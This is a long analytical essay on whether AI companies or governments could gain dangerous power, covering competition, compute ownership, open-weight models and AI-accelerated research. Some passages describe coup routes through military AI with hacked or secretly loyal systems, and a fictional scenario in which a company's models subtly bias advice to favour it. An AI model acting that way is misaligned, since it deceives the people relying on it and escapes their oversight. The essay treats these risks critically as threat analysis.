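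Even a company's home government may not dare to act against it. Once a government relies on a company to analyze intelligence or defend its networks, shutting that company down would damage the government itself. The same is true if a large part of the stock market or of business investment depends on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* recalls that in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, governments found that some banks were too big to fail. Chesterman concludes that a technology company too big to regulate is too big. But breaking up a company does the most damage once it has grown to that size.

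A government that is able but reluctant to act in ordinary times may act quickly after a shock, and Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions require one. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Parliament also intervened in the East India Company's affairs after the financial collapse of 1772 and again after the uprising of 1857. These cases suggest that states do eventually use their powers, but often after the damage is done, so they offer some comfort if that damage can be repaired.

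### Why power might spread anyway

Competition could limit the companies without any help from governments. *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in Mint, accepts that a company with self-improving AI might gain a month or two on its rivals, but doubts that it would stay ahead. Models already overtake one another regularly, AI companies hire each other's staff, and a follower may discover a technique that puts it in front. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which similarly claimed that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning no lasting barrier to competitors.

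If this is right, a supplier can't do much to threaten a government. Suppose a ministry depends on the best model, and the next best is six months behind. If the first company withdraws its service, the ministry can switch to the second model. It loses six months of progress plus the cost of switching, so the company can't extract concessions worth more than that. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the threat further because their developers can't take back copies that have already been downloaded.

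The fullest case that society will have time to adapt comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades as people and institutions change the way they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

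They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. A laboratory can speed up invention much more easily than it can speed up change at a hospital or a court.

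Their evidence comes partly from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and safety is a major reason. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One signal in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

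Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults said they used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown too fast for them to be a guide to current use. But they still show that many people can try a technology without much of their work depending on it.

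In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If they are right, a company can't on its own turn a better model into control over a country's institutions. A bank, a hospital or a ministry can refuse a system, limit what it may do or demand human approval for its decisions, and regulators can require any of these. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

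Despite the advances of 2026, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades, not months or years, in an interview that year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If so, companies can't yet automate AI research, the first step on the fast route to corporate power. But the essay's subtitle describes its evidence as early and drawn from two case studies, which can show that agents fall short today but not how long they will continue to.

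### Where slow adoption offers no protection

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits will hold back its progress. The examples of sepsis and criminal sentencing don't settle that disagreement, because they come from areas where mistakes are dangerous and regulation is heavy. Software development has fewer such barriers, as Anthropic's reliance on Claude for its own code shows.

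Narayanan and Kapoor concede a more important exception, which is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They made this concession in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. Like a hacker, a company that uses a model internally doesn't need any customer's consent, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't protect anyone if the company's leaders, or its systems, used the model to break into other people's networks.

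To deal with misuse, they propose resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months and that open-weight models are only months behind, so restricting a few companies would delay misuse only briefly. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses, as the software industry did when computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. They also want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders better, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI.

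This plan needs a capable government, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States may not have one. They write that decades of added veto points and procedures have made it hard for the federal government to act. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. The argument that society will adapt therefore depends more on the state than it first appears to.

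Competition among companies also doesn't necessarily return power to governments. Five equally good AI companies would each have less power than a single dominant one, but all five might know more than the regulator and oppose the same law. A state that depends on their AI could use the competition to negotiate lower prices, but if all five were American, the US government could still order them to cut that state off.

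Even with five suppliers, a customer may not be able to switch easily. A ministry that has built its records, staff training and software around one company's products may stay even when a rival's model is better and cheaper. Narayanan himself has raised this problem. In July 2026, he and Akash Kapur published an essay that, according to its title, is about the risk of "enterprise lock-in".

The two sceptical arguments can also work against each other, because competition may contain the companies in a way that also weakens the state's control over AI. Governments find it easiest to control AI when a few companies make it in a few large data centres. If thousands of people can run a powerful open-weight model on their own machines, no company can pressure a government by threatening to withhold it, but governments also lose the ability to order it withdrawn.

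### Why concentration alone proves no catastrophe

Even if the sceptics are wrong and a few companies do acquire enormous influence, disaster wouldn't automatically follow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence needs its own evidence. Permanent disempowerment, for example, would require people to hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. The first step doesn't prove the others, because people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule the system, the option of replacing it and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

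Sienicki and Sienicki write about humanity's relationship to AI, but the same test applies to governments and companies. Anyone who predicts that an AI company will become dangerously powerful should be able to explain how it would misuse its influence, and why courts, elections, competitors and its own employees would fail to stop it or undo the harm. Citing a high valuation or a long list of government contracts doesn't explain either.

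The test also applies to Bremmer and Suleyman's argument that AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is society's ability to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap grows if AI improves faster than control does. The formula shows why comparing these speeds isn't enough to establish danger, since safeguards may still be strong enough as the gap grows, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide. It can't produce a forecast, because there is no agreed unit for measuring either quantity.

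This objection is stronger against predictions of permanent catastrophe than against predictions of serious harm. Britain eventually brought the East India Company under control, but too late to help the victims of the famine in Bengal.

People who expect institutions to correct a company's abuses of power also need evidence, particularly that those institutions wouldn't all fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that courts, legislators, journalists and outside auditors each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an abuse. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1 per cent. If all four rely on what the company chooses to disclose, one deception could mislead them all, and the chance could be close to 30 per cent. In practice they do depend on the company for information, because much of what they would need to know is known only inside it.

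## The case that governments, alone or with companies, are the greater danger

Bremmer, in his early work, and Walt, in his reply, both ask whether companies or states will end up more powerful. Other writers think this is the wrong question to worry about. Some fear any extreme concentration of power, whoever holds it. Others fear a head of state who controls advanced AI and no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. Still others expect companies and governments to join forces, with neither restraining the other.

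### Extreme concentration, whoever holds it

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes the broadest of these fears in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She worries about a world in which a handful of people, whether executives, officials or both, make all the important decisions about the future. That world is a long way off. By the profile's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

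Hadshar expects several processes to reinforce one another. Someone could use AI to seize control of an institution, or a country or company could become rich enough to bypass institutions. People could also lose the ability to understand what was happening in time to organise against it, because developers kept secrets, events moved too fast, or advice from AI systems favoured the companies that built them.

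The route through wealth favours countries over companies, because countries start far ahead. Suppose a country or company begins with a share *s* of world output, and its output relative to the rest of the world's grows by a factor of *r* each year. Its share reaches 99 per cent after log(99(1 − *s*)/*s*) / log(*r*) years. If relative output doubled every year, a country that began with a quarter of world output would need about 8 years, and a company that began with a thousandth would need about 17. At 10 per cent growth a year, the country would need 60 years and the company 121. Either would have to stop rivals from copying its AI the whole time, and 80,000 Hours calls this route speculative.

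Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), offer a more exact definition with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The outcome must also become entrenched, as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist, an idea they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber.

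The definition has no numerical thresholds, such as a share of world output, so people will disagree about when a case qualifies. But all three conditions have to hold at once, which excludes many cases. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those shares could help someone acquire power, but they don't show that anyone has used it to disempower a majority. Stead and Hobbs mean a majority of the world's people, so even a successful coup in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of them, wouldn't qualify unless the new rulers went on to dominate other countries.

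Entrenchment would make such a regime worse than earlier tyrannies, which eventually ended. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar points out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single world power would have no rivals. Dictators also die, but AI systems could keep enforcing their wishes afterward. Hadshar adds that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

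Concentration could also reduce some risks. A sole developer would have less reason to neglect safety because it would have no competitors, and fewer people could get AI's help with biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but says that competing to become the sole developer could push rivals to take reckless risks. It leaves open whether concentration would raise or lower the other dangers of AI overall.

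The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the field is tiny and some of their work is connected. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem. Hadshar's employer published the analysis of AI-enabled coups, and she commented on drafts of Stead and Hobbs's definition.

### A ruler who no longer needs people

A government already has much of what a company would need to seize power, including an army, police, prisons and a public used to obeying it. Walt counts on such powers to contain companies. But a head of state could also turn them against the public. One of the main obstacles to this has been that no ruler can exercise them alone.

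Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could lead a challenge or a coup. Forethought points out that soldiers, officials and workers further down can refuse to cooperate. The uprising of 1857, which ended the East India Company's rule, began as a mutiny among the company's Indian soldiers.

Whether an illegal plan leaks depends as much on how many people it requires as on their courage. Suppose that one in a hundred people who learned of the plan would report it, and that each decided independently. A plan known to 1,000 people would almost certainly leak, while one known to ten would stay secret about nine times in ten. Large projects can still keep secrets if few participants know the purpose. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak and told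 most of them very little about its purpose.

AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. 80,000 Hours describes three ways to gain control of enough military AI for a coup: hacking it, giving it a secret loyalty, or openly training it to obey a particular official instead of the law. A company would probably have to use one of the two covert methods. A head of state might be able to specify obedience in the purchase contract, since armed forces already take orders from the top. Openly loyal AI is therefore the one of Forethought's three risk factors that best suits a head of state.

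Existing law may not prevent this kind of abuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a government that records every conversation held in public, which he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow. Until now, people have had some protection because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were disloyal. Amodei also worries that a handful of people could operate an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation.

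A ruler might not be able to do all this. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, and armed forces have good reason to be wary of weapons that obey one person. A ruler would also have to trust the AI systems, which is risky if they don't reliably pursue the goals their owners give them. Unless the government builds its own models, it also depends on people at the company that supplies them, who may refuse to help.

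An AI company that can refuse a government's demands is a check on that government, so measures to restrain AI companies could backfire. Hadshar tells Qureshi that government oversight of AI laboratories might make it harder for executives to stage a coup but easier for officials to abuse their position. Audits that search models for secret loyalties could have the same effect. For example, a well-meaning company might have hidden a mechanism that would disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and the auditors would remove it. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a "warning shot" for such risks.

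A company's hidden mechanism for switching off an army's AI is a weak argument against audits. It would give the company a weapon against the state, and the public would have to trust unelected executives to use it well. 80,000 Hours itself recommends auditing models for secret loyalties.

The worry about government oversight is more serious, but it is strongest when the executive has exclusive control over AI. If only the president's appointees can inspect and direct the companies, an ambitious president gains a great deal of power. The president gains much less if legislators and independent auditors see the same information and can use comparable AI. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release widely, and Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive could help oversee autonomous weapons.

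### When officials and executives need each other

A government and its suppliers may also stop restraining each other because both benefit from the arrangement. Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, calls this a "frightening fusion" of technological and state power. In 2021, he had described Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as believing technology could make governments obsolete. By May 2025, he thought they were trying to capture the government instead.

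Part of Bremmer's explanation is that AI and other advanced technologies can't reach full scale without state support, so their developers need allies in Washington. Competition with China also makes governments favour national champions, such as Microsoft and the software company Palantir, which profit from close ties to the state. Bremmer warns that public institutions could end up serving the goals of "a narrow tech elite".

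Bremmer's main example was Musk, who helped to pay for Trump's campaign and then received broad authority over the federal government while keeping control of his companies. Bremmer wrote that Musk had used this authority to purge civil servants and amass government data, and speculated, without giving evidence, that Musk's AI company, xAI, might be training models on that data. Musk left his government post within weeks of the essay's publication, which suggests that his formal authority depended on the president's favour more than Bremmer's account implied.

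Bremmer thinks China has reached a similar result from the other direction, because its technology companies serve the Communist Party. In his view, both systems put power and control ahead of consent and accountability. Whether officials or executives hold more power may matter little to citizens who have no say in either system.

Sharma and Monalisa argue in The Indian Express that public authority "increasingly operates through privately built systems", though technology companies aren't replacing the state. Their example is Palantir, which sells operational software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. It has also published a 22-point manifesto about national purpose, military power and AI weapons, which is unusual for a software supplier.

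Palantir's work shows how dependence on a supplier can develop, although Palantir isn't a frontier AI company. A police force that uses a supplier's software to combine and search its records may come to rely on the supplier's way of classifying people, which would make it harder to switch. But the police still give the orders, and the supplier still needs their money. Sharma and Monalisa don't identify a decision that Palantir made in place of officials, so their column is stronger evidence of the company's reach than of its control over government.

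In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, argues that populist leaders and large technology firms both gain when regulators, independent courts and international rules weaken. He says the leaders see these institutions as obstacles to decisive action, while the firms see them as barriers to growth and to the use of data. He cites US proposals to weaken independent agencies and reduce antitrust enforcement, which would give the firms more freedom whether or not they had asked for it.

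A shared interest doesn't prove that governments and companies are working together, and they don't always share one. Amodei supports transparency laws for AI companies and export controls on chips, and says that US policymakers have largely rejected even simple proposals of this kind. Fortunato's argument is most useful as a warning about elections, because a government that comes to power promising to control big technology companies may weaken the courts and agencies that could have controlled them.

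80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029, Apex builds an AI system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government fears that China will catch up, so it puts all US AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of the country's AI compute, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the attempt fails. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but nobody outside the company has AI good enough to detect the bias.

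The story is fictional and assumes that nobody gets a second opinion from a rival's model, but it illustrates a real difficulty for plans to bring AI companies under public control. Apex has only a third of the votes, and gains most of its influence by supplying the information the other members rely on.

### How Amodei ranks the threats

Amodei goes further than most of these writers and ranks the actors he fears. The ranking is unusual because it comes from the head of an AI company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

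| Rank | Who might seize power | Amodei's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | It governs the country second only to the United States in AI, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state |
| 2 | Democracies with competitive AI | They need AI for defence, but it could let a few people evade the safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on citizens |
| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and run frontier models, but could not develop new ones |
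| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and up to hundreds of millions of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei ranks the potential threats by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. AI companies stand out only on access to AI, so these criteria almost guarantee that they rank below China's government. He gives no probabilities. The ranking also treats companies and governments separately, although he worries elsewhere in the essay about the ties between them.

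He sees some danger in the companies too. Much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for a company to do, but he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control such companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

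Amodei treats private fortunes as a separate danger. He estimates that John D. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2 per cent of US GDP in his day, and that the same share would be about $600 billion now. Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei concedes that wealth and annual output are different kinds of quantity, but thinks the ratio is still a fair way to compare the very rich of different periods.

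He expects much larger fortunes if AI can do most human work. He estimates that the world's labour is worth about $60 trillion a year. A company whose AI did a quarter of that work at 20 per cent of the cost would earn $3 trillion a year. He imagines a valuation of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". A few people could then effectively control government policy, while everyone else lost influence because the economy no longer needed their work.

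Amodei thinks this has begun. AI data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He thinks this has made technology companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government hostile to AI regulation. His remedies include progressive taxes, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies. He and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That would reduce their fortunes, but much of their power comes from holding a majority of Anthropic's votes.

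Amodei has an obvious interest in this ranking, which places companies like his own last, and some of his remedies would help Anthropic. Denying chips to China would hold back Chinese competitors, and arming democracies with AI would bring business to companies that sell it to them. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an outside force, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

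Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental*, quotes Amodei's reply to such suspicions, that "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". The essay makes that harder to believe, since Amodei notes that Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it spoke out on policy. The warnings clearly didn't prevent that growth, though they may not have caused it. On the other hand, a tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic money. Amodei's main reason for considering governments a greater danger than companies is that they already have the means of coercion, and that argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

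### How far voters and courts protect people

People who would still rather trust governments can reply that voters can remove a government. Sharma and Monalisa point out that citizens can also challenge laws and scrutinise public institutions, but cannot see or influence most of the important decisions inside an AI company. Companies do answer to courts, so the main difference is that citizens cannot vote them out.

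That difference doesn't help most of the world. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, including China, one of the two home states. Citizens of a democratic dependent state can replace their own government, but they have no vote in the United States, whose government can order a company to cut them off. A foreign government is about as unaccountable to them as a foreign company.

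Even in the United States, elections may come too slowly for voters to object before a president gains and uses new abilities from AI. If automated research doubled the speed of AI progress, as in the example from Stix and colleagues, a four-year presidential term would contain eight years of progress at the earlier pace.

Elections could also continue without deciding much. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to abolish the vote, but she imagines parties using AI systems to choose candidates, with those systems favouring the companies that built them. Few people have jobs, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and voters are satisfied because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This scenario requires nearly everyone to stop caring about anything except money, which voters have rarely done.

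Courts have a different weakness, because they rely on other people to enforce their rulings. A judge can declare an order illegal, but officials and soldiers have to refuse to carry it out. If AI systems do those people's jobs and obey the president, the ruling may have no effect. This is the situation that some people fear from an AI-equipped head of state, and it is where courts offer the least protection.

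For now, governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives voters leverage. Hadshar thinks AI might increase that leverage by making it easier for many people to coordinate. Voters could use it to demand that military AI obey the law rather than any named official. But 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards when they become inconvenient, so the protection would last only if no single leader could repeal it.

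## Can a few companies keep a lasting lead?

An AI company can pressure a government by withholding its best model only if nobody else sells one nearly as good. Since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, no company has kept a long lead in public rankings. But the leaders keep coming from the same few companies, most of which rent their computers from an equally small group of suppliers. One company could still pull away if AI speeds up AI research enough, and public rankings may miss a lead held by a company that hasn't released its best model.

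### Why scale favours a few suppliers

A developer has to pay for a model before the first customer arrives, while each later use costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see this cost structure as a strong push towards a concentrated market. Suppose a company spends $2 billion to develop a model and $5 a month to serve each user. If *N* people use the model for *T* months, the average monthly cost per user is:

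$2 billion / (*N* × *T*) + $5

| Users | Cost if the model sells for 24 months | Cost if it sells for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $13.33 | $38.33 |
| 100 million | $5.83 | $8.33 |

The company with 100 million users can charge each user less than its smaller rival spends per user and still make a profit. It can also spread the $2 billion cost over many industries, because the same model can check computer code, plan holidays and give health advice.

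Fast obsolescence may help challengers because the leader's model is soon out of date, but it also gives every company less time to recover its costs. At a price of $10 a month, of which $5 goes towards development, a company needs about 17 million users if its model sells for two years and 67 million if it sells for six months. A market of 200 million users could support twelve such companies in the first case but only three in the second. The lead can therefore change hands often even as fewer companies are able to compete for it.

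The fixed cost of developing a model is much larger than the cost of the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. Followers can avoid some of this cost, because a company that learns which experiments worked can skip many that failed.

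Korinek and Vipra warn that rising development costs push the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. A growing market has the opposite effect. They could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster, and this is still unclear. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of frontier development multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth at AI companies of about threefold a year.

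Competition can itself drive companies out. When products are nearly interchangeable, rivals undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more user. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024. In the example, the price would fall to $5 and nobody would recover the $2 billion. Investors can cover such losses for years, as OpenAI's are doing, but not forever. Many early internet platforms went through similar losses before a shake-out left one or a few dominant firms.

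A smaller shake-out among AI developers began in 2024. Microsoft gave Inflection AI, which Suleyman led when he wrote with Bremmer, a $650 million licensing deal in exchange for hiring its co-founders and most of its staff. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment costs were an important factor in this deal and two similar ones.

Unlike social networks, AI products such as ChatGPT give each user little extra benefit when other people join, so users have less reason to all choose the same one. They may still stay with a familiar product out of habit.

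### How quickly rivals have caught up

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their account of the market within about a year. Their first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as the only model with a significant technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place on this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

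These figures count models, so they include cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times when the lead passed from one developer to another. The leaders also come from a small group of companies. For example, the first five models in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. The frequent changes therefore show that the leading companies compete with one another, but not that many other companies could join them.

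Epoch also finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress, and a company three points ahead would lose its lead in about two and a half months if it stopped improving.

Percentages are a less reliable way to measure a lead. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong considers a claim that the best model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. If so, he writes, this is no longer a winner-take-all market. But the index behind those figures has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage lead on it means little, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The short leads are better evidence for his conclusion than those percentages.

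Customers have switched companies too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market. The market survey that Korinek and Vipra use didn't list Anthropic separately. Less than three years later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was well above OpenAI's, even though habit may keep individual users from switching.

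Prices have fallen quickly as well. Korinek and Vipra calculate that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, or by more than three quarters a year. This makes the abilities of older models cheap for everybody, but it doesn't make the next model cheap to build.

#### Open-weight models and China

The best evidence on open-weight models comes from a test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

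| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in browser software that let the model run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it still broke into a whole simulated network without human help, which only a few closed models could do before. It also scored 32 per cent on the browser test, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model.

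When AI is improving quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a finding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier. So Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that open-weight models are only months behind, even though Kimi K3 did much worse than its closed rivals. The results don't show how many months behind Kimi K3 was, and hacking may not be typical of other abilities.

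Publishing a model's parameters doesn't give everyone the means to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for working space. A government or a university could easily afford that, but most people would have to rent the machines.

China is also furthest behind in compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the top US cloud companies. Segal's figure of 15 per cent instead measures the performance of China's computing clusters in May 2025. He also counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Chinese developers have remained competitive with far less hardware, which suggests that a large lead in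 compute doesn't produce an equally large lead in models.

### Who owns the computers

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated while the lead in models has kept changing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A summary in Epoch AI's newsletter shows the share rising from about 60 per cent to about two thirds over the same period, so the exact level is uncertain.

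Companies that own AI compute don't always use it to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta probably used less than half. A well-funded challenger could in principle rent some of the rest, but the leaders could rent it too, and they already have customers to help pay for it.

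New capacity costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which favours companies that can commit money far in advance, as Anthropic has done through long-term purchase commitments. Chip buying is also concentrated, with four or five customers accounting for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google is unusual because it develops frontier models, owns data centres and designs its own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it on Google's own chips. Google is therefore the obvious candidate for a lasting lead based on controlling its own supplies, but so far that control hasn't kept it in first place.

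Investment also ties these companies together. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as investors in Anthropic. This made Google an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and competitor. OpenAI also insisted that investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

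Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. This weakens the argument that a government can protect itself by switching suppliers. A ministry might buy from two AI developers as a precaution and still lose both services because of one data centre failure or one dispute with a cloud company.

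A high market share doesn't prove that a company can dictate terms, though. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that efficient firms can win a large share without competition weakening. A better test is whether customers can leave. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and worried that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI now buys from at least two other providers. The largest AI developers can evidently find new suppliers, but small developers with less to spend may find it harder.

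### AI that speeds up AI research

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI helps to build better AI. This feedback loop could break the pattern of short leads. Korinek and Vipra think the loop could let the leader keep moving further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published signs that AI is speeding up their work. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

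| Company | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Productivity gain that its own staff attributed to Claude | about 4-fold | People may overestimate how much a tool helps them |
| Anthropic | Lines of code accepted per engineer per day | about 8-fold increase from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 64 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models | Decisions are only one part of research |
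| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent running AI for internal coding | 100-fold increase in six months | The share measures use, not results |

OpenAI's figure is less dramatic than it sounds because the share started small. It can't exceed 100 per cent, so to grow 100-fold it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it has reached 10 per cent.

None of these measures shows whether the process can keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps getting faster even if the company adds no more researchers or chips. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

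#### The 15 per cent threshold

Their test follows one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the company's research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that whenever efficiency triples, research effort has to triple just to keep progress at the same speed.

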